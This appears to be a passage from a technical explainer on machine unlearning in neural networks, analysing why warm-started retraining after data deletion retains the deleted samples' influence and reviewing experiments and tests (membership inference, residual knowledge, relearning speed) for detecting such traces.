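Retraining therefore leaves the network unchanged for two separate reasons. The residuals are zero, so no parameter receives an update. The output's gradients with respect to unit B's parameters are also zero on the retained data, so B would stay fixed even if the residuals were nonzero. If unit A were changed so that the network no longer fitted the retained samples, retraining could repair A but would not change B.

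A cold start does not always produce $\operatorname{relu}(x)$, because a unit may be off on both retained samples at initialisation and then keep its random initial weights. Unlike the weights that a warm start keeps, these do not depend on the label 4.

Adding noise is a poor remedy in this network. Suppose a cold start would have given B an output weight of 0. At $\varepsilon\approx1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise formula for regression gives a standard deviation of about five times the difference between the warm-start and cold-start parameters. To hide a difference of 4, the developer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 20 to parameters no larger than 4.

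Few real networks have a unit that responds to only one sample. When the same units respond to retained and deleted samples, making the retained residuals nonzero causes training to update the shared parameters, which also changes the prediction for the deleted sample. If the retained residuals are all zero, training leaves the parameters unchanged, however many units the samples share.

Part of the first layer stays fixed even with shared units and non-zero residuals. The gradient for a first-layer unit's incoming weights is a weighted sum of the retained inputs, whatever the loss and however many layers follow. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the component of those weights that is perpendicular to all the retained inputs. For example, if the deleted job was the only one that included an oven, every first-layer weight attached to the oven feature keeps its old value.

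### When training stops before zero loss

Real training usually stops with small residuals, so the gradient on the retained samples is small but not zero. Suppose the original training of the two-unit network had stopped with an output weight of 0.98 on unit A and 3.9 on unit B. The network would output 0.98 at $x=1$ and 3.91 at $x=2$. A warm start with small steps raises A's weight to 1, which fits the retained samples, and does not change B's. The output at $x=2$ becomes $2+1.95=3.95$, which is closer to the deleted label than it was before retraining.

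In general, a warm start from an almost interpolating network does not have to go far. If the network is nearly linear in its parameters over the distance involved, the algebra for linear models applies with output gradients in place of inputs. Gradient descent goes to the nearest parameter setting that fits the retained data, at a distance of at most

$$\frac{\|r\|}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is the vector of retained residuals and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the output gradients. This bound depends on how well the original network fits the retained data, and not on how much the deletion should change it. Block and colleagues give a similar explanation for the image networks in their experiments that often stayed near the original model: a model that is already almost optimal on the retained data provides only weak gradients.

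The widely used Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so small gradients can still produce steps of normal size, and the parameters may move further before they settle. Parameters with a gradient of exactly zero, such as those of unit B, still do not move.

### Random batches

Training on small random batches makes the gradient noisy, but with squared error this noise does not move the network away from an interpolating solution, because every batch has zero gradient there. Near such a solution, the noise is proportional to the residuals, so it shrinks as the fit improves.

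Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can also change the network's weights, because it alters the outputs and makes the residuals non-zero. Random changes to the inputs have a similar effect. Neither guarantees that the network loses what it learned from the deleted data. For example, unit B's weights stay fixed under dropout because the unit is already off on both retained samples.

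### Cross-entropy keeps the network moving

Classifiers usually train with *cross-entropy*, which for two classes is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-q})$ with $q=y\,f(\theta,x)$. As in logistic regression on separable data, the loss never reaches zero, so no network satisfies the assumptions of Block and colleagues' theorem. In the gradient, the residual's place goes to the factor

$$-\frac{y}{1+e^{q}},$$

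which is small for a confident network but never zero. At $q=10$ its size is 0.000045. Warm-started retraining therefore keeps changing the parameters, though very slowly. One exception is *label smoothing*, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a value such as 0.95. The loss then has its minimum at a finite output, and a network that reaches this minimum on every sample has a zero gradient again.

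This drift can leave the deleted sample's influence in place. Suppose a network with two hidden units computes

$$N(x)=\operatorname{relu}(w_1x)+\operatorname{relu}(w_2x),$$

and that its training data are $x=1$ and $x=-1$, both with label $1$. A unit with a positive weight responds only to $x=1$, and one with a negative weight responds only to $x=-1$. Fitting both samples therefore takes one unit of each kind. Suppose training stops at $w_1=7$ and $w_2=-7$, where the network gives each sample a 99.9% probability of belonging to its class.

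The developer deletes $x=-1$ and continues training. The retained sample produces a gradient for $w_1$ only, so $w_1$ keeps growing and $w_2$ stays at $-7$. The network remains 99.9% confident about the deleted sample, however long it trains. In a cold start where $w_2$ began at $-0.1$, it would stay there, and the confidence would be about 52%.

The old weight shrinks relative to $w_1$, but slowly. If the loss is a sum over samples and the original weights started near zero, doubling $w_1$ from 7 to 14 takes about 1,100 times as many steps as the original training.

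### Why two-layer networks have many stationary directions

In the long run, the logistic loss fixes a direction for the parameters, as it does for linear classifiers. Melamed and colleagues study networks of the form

$$N(\theta,x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}u_j\operatorname{relu}(w_j^{\top}x),$$

where each output weight $u_j$ is $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$ and stays fixed, while the vectors $w_j$ are trainable and together form $\theta$. Multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so only the direction of $\theta$ decides the predicted class.

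They build on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It concerns gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, once the loss is so low that the network must be classifying every training sample correctly. The direction of the parameters then converges to a *stationary point* of the margin-maximisation problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(\theta,x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

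At a stationary point, the parameters are a weighted sum of output gradients,

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta N(\theta,x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

and only samples that meet their constraint exactly, with $y_iN(\theta,x_i)=1$, can have $\lambda_i>0$.

For a linear classifier, each constraint is a linear inequality, so the permitted parameters form a convex set. That set has a single shortest vector, which is also the only stationary point. In a ReLU network, the output gradients depend on which units are on for each sample. The conditions for a stationary point can hold separately for different on-off patterns, so there may be many stationary points, and some may be much longer than the shortest permitted vector.

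The two-unit classifier has three stationary points when $x=1$ is its only training sample. The point $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where both units contribute equally to the output, has the smallest norm. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are also stationary if the unit with zero weight is treated as inactive.

The direction a cold start approaches depends on the random signs of its initial weights. If both weights start positive, they grow together and approach the direction of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If only one starts positive, the network fits the data with that weight alone. If both start negative, the network never learns. When each sign is equally likely, a third of the cold starts that succeed approach the shared solution.

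A warm start never achieves exact unlearning here. Even with unlimited training, warm and cold starts produce different distributions over the parameter vector's direction. Fitting the deleted sample required a unit with a negative weight, and nothing in the retained data reverses that unit. The warm start loses the deleted sample's share of the parameter vector, but the sample has already influenced which stationary point the network approaches.

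### How far the original network is from a retrained one

Because retraining can lead to many directions, Melamed and colleagues test whether an unlearned network's direction is close to that of some approximately stationary point for the retained data, rather than to one particular reference. The network passes if the cosine of the angle between the two is at least $1-\tau$ for a small tolerance $\tau$. They describe this as a necessary condition, since a retrained network would itself be close to such a point. It is not sufficient for exact unlearning, because the warm-started two-unit classifier eventually passes for any positive $\tau$ even though its distribution over directions is wrong.

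They also show that leaving the original network unchanged fails the test by an amount of order $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training samples. Specifically, it passes only if

$$\tau\ \ge\ \frac{C}{m}-C\,(\epsilon_d+\epsilon+\tilde\epsilon)$$

for some constant $C>0$. The quantity $\epsilon_d$ limits how far the inputs are from being perpendicular. The other two measure how far the original network and the comparison point are from exact stationarity. The remark for two-layer networks has a plus sign before the bracket, but its proof leads to a minus.

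That proof also sums over the hidden units before multiplying, which is not valid in general. For exactly perpendicular inputs of length 1, there is a direct argument. The original $\theta$ is a sum of $m$ terms, one for each sample, and these terms are perpendicular to each other. Any stationary point for the retained data is a sum of $m-1$ terms, all perpendicular to the deleted sample's term. If every sample turns on the same number of hidden units, the $m$ terms have equal length, so the deleted one accounts for $1/m$ of the squared length of $\theta$. The cosine is then at most

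$$\sqrt{1-\frac1m}\approx1-\frac{1}{2m}.$$

With 1,000 samples, this is 0.9995, which corresponds to an angle of about 1.8 degrees. An unchanged network could therefore pass a test with tolerance $\tau=0.001$.

When the inputs are perpendicular, the network's output for the deleted sample comes entirely from that sample's own term. Removing the term turns the network by only 1.8 degrees but reduces that output from its full margin to zero.

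Retraining from a warm start cannot make this change. Every gradient step adds multiples of the retained inputs to the vectors $w_j$, and those inputs are perpendicular to the deleted input $x$. The products $w_j^{\top}x$ therefore stay the same, and so does the network's output for $x$, however long retraining continues.

These results assume inputs that are much closer to perpendicular than real data. Melamed and colleagues require the inner product of any two inputs to have an absolute value of at most $\epsilon_d/(4mn)$, with $\epsilon_d\le0.01$. For ten samples and ten hidden units, this limit is at most 0.000025, while two random unit vectors with 1,000 entries typically have an inner product of about 0.03 in absolute value. When inputs overlap this much, retraining on the retained data can change the output for the deleted sample, and the $1/m$ bound no longer applies.

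## Comparing warm-started networks with networks trained from scratch

A real network usually doesn't fit every sample exactly, so a warm start changes it and may remove some of the deleted data's influence. A developer can find out how much by training other networks from scratch on the retained data and comparing their outputs with those of the warm-started network. Because this takes several full training runs, it is more suitable for testing the procedure beforehand than for repeating at every deletion.

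### How to run the comparison

1. Train an original model on all the data and record every setting.
2. Choose the data to delete, and continue training the original model on the rest. This is the warm start.
3. Train several cold starts on the same retained data, each with its own random initial weights and batch order. Use the same optimiser, penalty and image augmentation as in the warm start. An *epoch* is one pass through the training data, and each cold start should run for as many epochs as the original training and the warm start together.
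4. Measure the distances between the networks' outputs.
5. Repeat the whole process with new original models and other deletions.

For two networks $f$ and $g$ and test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, a simple measure is the average distance

$$d(f,g)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|f(x_j)-g(x_j)\|.$$

The *warm-start gap* is the average distance between a warm-started network and one trained from scratch. The *spread* is the average distance between two networks trained from scratch. The gap is meaningful only relative to the spread, because networks trained from scratch also differ from one another.

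In the two-job oven example, where warm starts predict 3 hours for the deleted job and cold starts about $1\pm0.1$, the spread is 0.11 hours and the gap is 2, so the warm start has clearly failed. If the initial oven weight has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.1, the spread is 2.26 and the gap is 2.33, which no longer looks unusual. Unlearning has still failed, because all warm starts predict exactly 3 while cold starts vary widely. To detect this, the developer also has to compare warm starts with each other:

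$$2\,\bar d(W,C)-\bar d(W,W')-\bar d(C,C').$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are warm starts from separately trained original models, $C$ and $C'$ are cold starts, and each bar is an average over pairs of runs. The expected value of this quantity, the *energy distance*, is zero if warm and cold starts have the same distribution of outputs on each test input, and positive otherwise. In the example it is about 2.4.

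Two regression networks that fit the retained data exactly make the same predictions on every retained input but may differ elsewhere. A distance measured only on retained data can therefore be zero even if the warm-started network has lost none of the deleted data's influence. The developer should also compare the networks on the deleted inputs and on new inputs that resemble them.

Distances between weights are less useful, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) compared six unlearning methods with retraining, using photographs of 105 celebrities and ten random seeds. They deleted all photographs of one person at a time from the training data of a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. The average distance between unlearned and retrained weights was between 31.5 and 32.3 for all six methods. But on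 new photographs of the deleted person, the unlearned networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 89 percentage points above the retrained network's.

Repeating the warm start from a single original model is not enough. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the two sources of variation. With $I$ original models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average result is

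$$\frac1I\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ comes from differences between original models and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ from randomness in the unlearning. More runs from the same original model reduce only the part that comes from unlearning. A warm start with full-batch gradient descent has no randomness at all, so ten repeats would give ten identical networks.

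Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 original ResNet-18 networks per dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times from each. For one method, which damages the network with noise and then repairs it, the variance of the accuracy on deleted classes averaged 38.6 between original networks and 22.9 between runs from the same original network. With these variances, ten runs from one original network would give the mean accuracy a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one run from each of ten original networks would give 2.5. None of the methods they tested is a plain warm start, so its variances may be different, but the standard errors are calculated the same way for any method. They also found that retrained networks usually varied less in accuracy than unlearned networks from different original networks. When computing time is short, extra original networks are therefore likely to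 be more useful than extra retrained networks.

The gap and the spread should also be measured after the same amount of training. When Yu and colleagues repeated their unlearning experiments on a language model with four seeds, the runs agreed closely for the first few steps and then drifted apart. A spread measured early would make a later gap look more significant than it is.

### The gap after deleting one sample

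Bae and colleagues measured the warm-start gap while studying why influence functions predict the effect of retraining so poorly in neural networks. They went from cold-start retraining to the influence function's estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measured how much the outputs changed at each step. The first step changes only the starting point, so it measures the warm-start gap separately from the effects of the other four. Those steps add a penalty for moving away from the original model, correct for incomplete training, and introduce two approximations.

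They trained an original model, chose 20 training samples at random, and deleted them one at a time. The MLPs had two hidden layers and no penalty on the weights. The original training took 1,000 epochs and the warm start another 500. The cold start ran for 1,500 epochs from the original model's initial weights and used the original batch order for the first 1,000.

| Model | Data | Warm-start gap |
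|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a squared penalty | Cancer diagnosis | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression with a squared penalty | Diabetes diagnosis | 0.000 |
| MLP, 128 units per layer | Concrete strength | 0.079 ± 0.008 |
| MLP, 128 units per layer | Energy use of buildings | 0.016 ± 0.001 |
| MLP, 1,024 units per layer | 10% of MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.208 ± 0.732 |
| MLP, 1,024 units per layer | 10% of FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.968 ± 0.545 |

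All four MLPs have a nonzero gap, whereas the gap for the logistic regressions is zero to three decimal places, as the theory predicts for their strongly convex objectives.

Bae and colleagues scaled the concrete and energy targets to a standard deviation of 1, so the gaps are about 8% and 2% of a standard deviation. The image classifiers' outputs must be raw class scores, since two vectors of probabilities can be at most 1.41 apart. A difference of 3 in raw scores may not change the predicted class. On MNIST, the variation is more than three times the mean. Distances cannot be negative, so a few runs must account for most of that mean.

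These figures show that warm and cold starts reach different networks, but not how much of the difference comes from the deleted sample. Reusing the initial weights and batch order removes some of the randomness, but Bae and colleagues don't report how much independent cold starts differ from each other. On FashionMNIST, removing one image out of about 6,000 is unlikely to change the others' scores by an average of 3. Small differences early in training probably grew over the 1,500 epochs, as they would between any two runs.

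They averaged the distance over the training set, which also makes traces of the deleted sample harder to find. Nearly all of these inputs are retained, and both networks fit them closely. In the regression tasks, a large difference at the deleted input would barely change the average.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of the deletion from the effect of extra training. They continued training the original model twice, once with the sample and once without it, and subtracted one result from the other. On MNIST, the correlation between the influence function's estimates and the actual changes in test loss rose from 0.21 for an ordinary warm start to 0.73. On the energy data, it rose from 0.44 to 0.92. This suggests that most of the change during an ordinary warm start came from the extra training. The same control is useful after a deletion, because if the network changes just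 as much when nothing has been deleted, the change is not evidence of unlearning.

Bae and colleagues also found that the gap for the MNIST network shrank as they increased *weight decay*, a squared penalty on the weights, and grew as they removed a larger share of the data. They attribute the effect of weight decay to the objective behaving more like a strictly convex one. But a penalty does not make a neural network's objective convex or guarantee a single solution. Their four convolutional networks had a weak squared penalty and still showed gaps between 4.4 and 13.4 on MNIST.

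### Deleted points that contradict the retained data

Block and colleagues chose deleted samples whose effect would be easy to see. In each of 20 trials, they drew 50 points from the curve $y=\sin x$ for $x$ between $-15$ and 15, and added five points with the false label 1.5. They trained a three-layer MLP with 300 units per hidden layer on all 55 points for 100,000 epochs. After deleting the five false points, they ran each unlearning method and measured the largest distance between the network's curve and the sine curve. The table gives the median of this distance over the 20 trials.

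| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent on the retained loss (warm start) | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| The same with noise in the gradients | 3.63 | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| The same with a ridge penalty | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Ascent on the deleted loss | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Descent on retained and ascent on deleted loss | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Block and colleagues' method | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

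The warm start improved with time, although gradient descent should not move an exactly interpolating network at all. One reason is that the original network probably still had small residuals after 100,000 epochs. The other is that Block and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay, which they call gradient descent. Adam's first step changes every parameter by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. The network with two hidden layers has 91,201 parameters, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the first step covers a distance of about 3 in parameter space. The original training used a learning rate of 0.001. For the warm start, they selected 0.0001 in the 10-epoch runs and 0.01 in the longer ones.

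Steps of that size can move the network away from its solution for the retained data, so that training has to find another. Weight decay also shrinks every parameter, including those that the retained data do not constrain. The result is therefore consistent with Block and colleagues' theorem about exact interpolation, but it shows that a warm-started network can leave its original solution when trained with large adaptive steps.

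After retraining, the network no longer fit some of the false labels. Five random points almost always include one where the false label of 1.5 is far above the sine curve, so a network that still passed through all five labels would have a worst error above 1.58 in about 96% of trials. After 1,000 epochs, half of the warm-started networks had a worst error of 1.58 or less.

The remaining error is harder to interpret, because Block and colleagues compare each network with the sine curve rather than with a cold start. A false label is at most 2.5 above the curve, so the median error of 3.38 after ten epochs must often come from places with no sample to fit. A cold start on 50 random points would have errors in such places too. Without knowing the typical error of a cold start, we cannot tell how much of the 1.58 comes from the deleted points, or whether the network with an error of 0.84 is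 closer to what retraining would have produced.

The tuning also favours some methods over others. Block and colleagues tried three learning rates for plain descent, but up to 432 combinations of settings for their own method. They selected each method's settings by its error against the true curve in the first five trials, which a developer who didn't know that curve could not do.

In another experiment, Block and colleagues trained networks to recognise coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, then deleted every image whose colour did not match its digit. Colour alone is enough to classify the retained images, and the cold start, trained only on those images, is known to rely on it. They tested the unlearned networks on images labelled by colour, on which the cold start scores 100% and a network that still uses shape scores 50%. After ten epochs with access to 10% of the retained data, plain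 descent had a median score of 73%, so it had moved only part of the way towards the cold start.

### Deleting many images

The clearest measurement for an image classifier comes from Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*. They deleted 5,000 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest. The retrained networks serve as a reference for comparison, which the sine-curve experiment lacks.

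Wu and colleagues prove that when the deleted samples are chosen at random, the reference model, trained only on the retained data, has the same expected accuracy on them as on new samples, since it has seen neither.

| | Deleted images | Retained images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start (3 networks) | 94.75% | 100.00% | 94.35% |
| Warm start (9 networks) | 99.74% | 99.84% | 93.82% |

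The networks trained from scratch behave as predicted. The warm-started networks do slightly worse on new images but classify almost every deleted image correctly, about 250 more than the networks trained from scratch. The deleted images come from the same distribution as the new ones, so the warm-started networks most likely still retain information about them.

Wu and colleagues also average the differences from retraining over these three accuracies and a membership score. The average is 3.98 for the warm starts and 0.13 for the retrained networks, so the gap is far outside the variation between cold starts. The warm starts cover three original models with three random deletions each. The experiment doesn't show how the gap would change with much longer training or a higher learning rate.

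Andreou and colleagues tested the deletion of a whole class in a face recognition experiment. With a ResNet-18, the warm-started network's accuracy on new photographs of the deleted person was $29.2\pm5.2$ percentage points higher than the retrained network's. A network trained without photographs of the person has not learned to associate that face with the name, so most of this recognition must come from the deleted photographs. However, they used random crops, flips and rotations in training but not in unlearning, so some of the difference may be due to augmentation rather than the starting point.

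The second network, a vision transformer, shows why measuring accuracy only on the deleted person's data is not enough. Its warm-started version matched the retrained one to within 0.1 points on that data but was $22.7\pm23.5$ points less accurate on everyone else's, so it lost much of what it should have kept along with the deleted person's data.

With a random 0.1% of the training images deleted instead, the ResNet-18's accuracy on those images differed from the retrained network's by $2.8\pm24.3$ points. That is at most 18 images, so classifying one more correctly changes the accuracy by more than 5 points. With so few deleted images, distances between the networks' outputs are a better measure than accuracy.

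### Experiments that add data

Much of the earlier evidence on warm starts comes from experiments that added data rather than deleting it. Ash and Adams trained each model on half of the training images, continued training it on all of them, and compared it with a model trained on all of them from a fresh initialisation. On CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, the accuracies on held-out images were as follows.

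| Model | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| Three-layer MLP | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Logistic regression | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The ResNet's accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so its 4.5-point loss in accuracy is well outside that spread. The MLP's loss was smaller, but it reached 7.3 points with Adam on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Logistic regression lost at most 0.9 points on any dataset. The three ResNets examined most closely all reached the maximum training accuracy.

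This result is relevant to deletion because it shows that a network's starting point can still affect its predictions after it has fitted all its data. It doesn't show that the network retains information about particular samples from its earlier training, because the final training set still includes the first half of the data. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of the deleted data's influence, because a warm-started network could match the accuracy of one trained from scratch and still be influenced by that data.

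Ash and Adams also found that the samples added later produced much larger gradients than those the network had already fitted. Deletion adds no such samples, so a network warm-started after a deletion has smaller gradients to move it away from its starting weights than the networks in their experiments had.

Ash and Adams then looked for training settings that would remove the loss of accuracy. They tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started ResNets did as well as those trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. The same trade-off probably applies to deletion, since settings that move a network away from its old solution also lose the time the warm start was meant to save. Ash and Adams' remedy was to shrink the weights and add noise before retraining.

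Later experiments give different results on how much a squared penalty helps. Ash and Adams found that it did not close the gap in a ResNet-18. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeats their procedure with 100 epochs in each phase. With a penalty, most of its smaller warm-started networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, but the penalty gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger convolutional network. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that warm starts are difficult because features a network has already learned may be much harder to replace than random initial weights, which are designed to be easy to overwrite. Its experiments test whether raising the learning rate again helps.

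The experiment closest to deletion is in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), where networks trained first on a complete dataset with some wrong labels and then on the same data with every label correct. In the second phase they reached nearly perfect training accuracy, as freshly initialised networks did, but they were less accurate than those networks on new images, and the gap grew with the share of wrong labels. The wrong labels therefore had a lasting effect despite being corrected. After a deletion, the retained data may contain nothing that corrects a wrong label, so its effect could be harder to remove.

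## Testing a warm-started network for traces of the deleted data

The distance between the outputs of warm-started and cold-started networks can show that the networks differ, but not whether the deleted data caused the difference. Other tests measure traces of the deleted data directly. On each of these tests, a warm-started network should get the same score as a cold-started one, and that score is often not zero.

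### Accuracy on the deleted data

The simplest test is to count how many deleted samples the network still classifies correctly. It is most informative when a whole class has been deleted. A network retrained from a cold start has no training samples labelled with that class, and training lowers the class's score on every sample, so the network gets almost all the deleted samples wrong.

Ding and colleagues deleted one class of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-18 from both a cold start and a warm start. The cold-started network misclassified all of the deleted images, but the warm-started one misclassified only 8.36%, so it still retained influence from the deleted data. Its accuracy on new images was 94.4%, close to the cold-started network's 94.8%, so measuring this accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

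A network that no longer recognises a deleted class may still be influenced by it, because changing the last layer alone can stop the recognition. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) deleted 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from the training data of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Five epochs of warm-started training reduced its accuracy on the deleted classes to 0.3%. When they gave each unlearned network a new last layer, trained only on the retained data, accuracy on the deleted classes fell to 0.0% for all eight methods. One of those networks had recognised every deleted image before the replacement, and its other layers had not changed.

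If the developer deletes randomly chosen samples, high accuracy on them is normal. Wu and colleagues proved that a cold-started network should do as well on these samples as on new ones, and the error rates in Ding and colleagues' random-deletion experiments fit this closely.

| Dataset | Network | Error on deleted images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cold start | 5.80% | 5.70% |
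| CIFAR-10 | Warm start | 0.18% | 5.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cold start | 24.75% | 25.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | Warm start | 0.11% | 24.55% |

The warm-started network's error rate is about 30 times higher on new CIFAR-10 images than on deleted ones, which is evidence that it retains traces of the deleted data. If the deleted images were chosen at random, a developer can make this comparison without training a cold-started network. An accuracy of 94% on the deleted images alone does not show whether a network retains traces of them.

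Pushing accuracy on the deleted data as low as possible would be a mistake, because doing so can ruin the classifier. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the deleted data to 20.0%, but accuracy on the retained and new images also fell to about 20%.

For a single deleted sample, a correct answer is informative only if a cold start would probably get it wrong. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a *memorisation score* that measures this:

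$$\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[f_{-i}(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $f$ is a network trained on all the data and $f_{-i}$ is one trained without sample $i$. The probabilities are over random training runs. A typical photograph of a cat scores near zero because other cats teach the network the same answer. A cat that someone labelled as a chair scores near one. If a network still calls that cat a chair after the deletion, it has very probably kept the deleted label. A developer who is rehearsing the procedure can add some mislabelled samples on purpose, delete them and check whether their labels survive.

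### Membership inference

A warm-started network may classify a deleted sample correctly, as a cold-started one would, but with more confidence than it has in new samples. *Membership inference* uses such differences to determine whether a sample was in the training set. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version, in which the tester trains a classifier to separate training samples from new ones by the network's output probabilities. The tester then applies the classifier to the deleted samples and records how often it fails to identify them as training data.

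The correct failure rate is not 100%. A cold start is confident about many images it has never seen, and the attack mistakes those for training images. After random deletions from CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues measured a failure rate of 13.9% for the cold start and 1.7% for the warm start. After the deletion of a whole class, the rates were 100% and 40.8%. (An early table in their paper swaps the headings for this measure and for accuracy on the retained data. A later table has them in the right order.)

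Hsu and colleagues deleted half the images of one CIFAR-10 class. The attack failed on 22.5% of the deleted images with the cold start, but on only 0.10% with the warm start and 0.07% with the original network, so by this measure the warm start had removed almost no trace of them.

A higher failure rate is better only until it reaches the cold start's rate. On a similar measure, Wu and colleagues report 12.6 for cold starts, 2.5 for warm starts and 37.0 for networks that gradient ascent had ruined.

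An attack that finds little trace of the deleted data may just be weak. Wu and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on a network from AMUN, an unlearning method that trains on slightly altered copies of the deleted images. This network classified 99.7% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 94.6% for the cold start, so the two networks clearly still differed. Yet the attack scored only 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

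The tester should give the attack only the new model. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, attacked small ridge classifiers after exact deletion. The attack did no better than guessing when it had only the new model, but scored 0.95 on the same scale for batches of 250 deleted samples when it also had the old one. A test that uses both models would therefore fail even a perfect deletion, for the same reason that comparing two regressions can reveal a deleted record.

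### Behaviour near the deleted samples

Training on a sample also changes a network's answers for similar inputs. Hsu and colleagues add a little random noise to each deleted image and count how often the network still gives the original label. They define the *residual knowledge* around a deleted sample $x$ with label $y$ as

$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

where $m$ is the unlearned network, $a$ is a cold start, and $x'$ is a random point within distance $\tau$ of $x$. They estimate it from 100 noisy copies of each deleted image and average over the images. A value above 1 means that the unlearned network recognises the copies more often than the cold start does.

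On CIFAR-10, the warm-started ResNet-18 had high residual knowledge, similar to the original network's. A warm-started ResNet-50 also had some residual knowledge on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

This result adds little for the CIFAR-10 network, which had already failed the two simpler tests. The measure is more useful for methods that nearly pass those tests. On a small five-class version of CIFAR-10, a method based on a linear approximation of the network came within an average of 3.2 percentage points of retraining across three accuracies and the membership test, but its residual knowledge stayed above 1.

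Hsu and colleagues give the retrained model a score of exactly 1 because they compare it with itself, but the ratio between two separate cold starts can average more than 1. Suppose one cold start recognises 50 of 100 noisy copies and another recognises all 100. Their ratio is 0.5 or 2, depending on which is the denominator, and the average of the two is 1.25. The tester should therefore calculate the ratio for pairs of cold starts before treating a value above 1 as a trace of the deleted data. The ratio is also undefined if the cold start in the denominator recognises none of the copies, as usually happens after a whole class is deleted.

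### How quickly the network relearns

Two networks can give the same outputs but store different information in their hidden layers, and further training can expose the difference. Hsu and colleagues trained each network on the deleted data again and counted the epochs until its loss on those data was within 5% of the original network's. The cold start needed 17.3 epochs on average and the warm start needed 0.2. The developer has to keep the deleted data until the test is over, run the test on a copy of the network, and then destroy the data and the copy.

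This test can catch methods that do reasonably well on the earlier tests. Combining descent on the retained loss with ascent on the deleted loss brought a network within 5 percentage points of the cold start on both error and membership inference. The network still relearned the deleted images in a single epoch.

A network sometimes regains a lost ability when it is trained further without the deleted data. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical rules, then used gradient ascent to suppress one rule. Further training on the other rules alone restored it within 60 epochs in 46% of runs. It never returned in networks trained to imitate the original network on only the other rules. Kodama and colleagues did not test warm starts, but their result is a reason to test a network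 on the deleted data again after any later training.

Dolgova and colleagues explain why equal outputs may not stay equal. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for sample $i$. One gradient step on the last layer, using sample $i$, changes the output for sample $j$ by

$$-\eta\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)\,g_i.$$

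Suppose one network has a hidden activation of 1 and an output weight of 2, while another has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1. Both output 2. If the label is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step on the output weight alone with $\eta=0.1$ reduces the first output to 1.8 and the second to 1.2.

### Comparing learned features

Dolgova and colleagues also compare the networks' last hidden layers directly. They run the networks on the same inputs and find the main patterns, which they call *features*, in how the layer's activations vary across inputs. Because features differ between random seeds, they compare 20 cold starts with 20 unlearned networks. For each feature of the cold starts, they find the closest match in any of the unlearned networks. The poorly matched features, weighted by their strength, give a score from 0 to 1 for how much is missing from the unlearned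 networks.

Searching only for leftovers of the deleted data would not be enough, because a cold start may learn something that the original model never had. Dolgova and colleagues prove this with an example in which the deleted samples are a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. Every sample has a label of $1$ or $-1$ and a simple clue that always matches it. It also has two numbers whose product has the same sign as the label in the retained data and the opposite sign in the deleted data. The product has size $\varepsilon$ in the retained samples and $1-\varepsilon$ in the deleted ones, so its average effect on the gradient is proportional to

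$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon-\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)=0.$$

The original model therefore learns only the simple clue. After the deletion, the product always agrees with the label. A network trained from a cold start learns to use the product, which outweighs the simple clue after enough training. The exact cancellation is contrived, and the few deleted samples need unusually large products to balance those of all the others.

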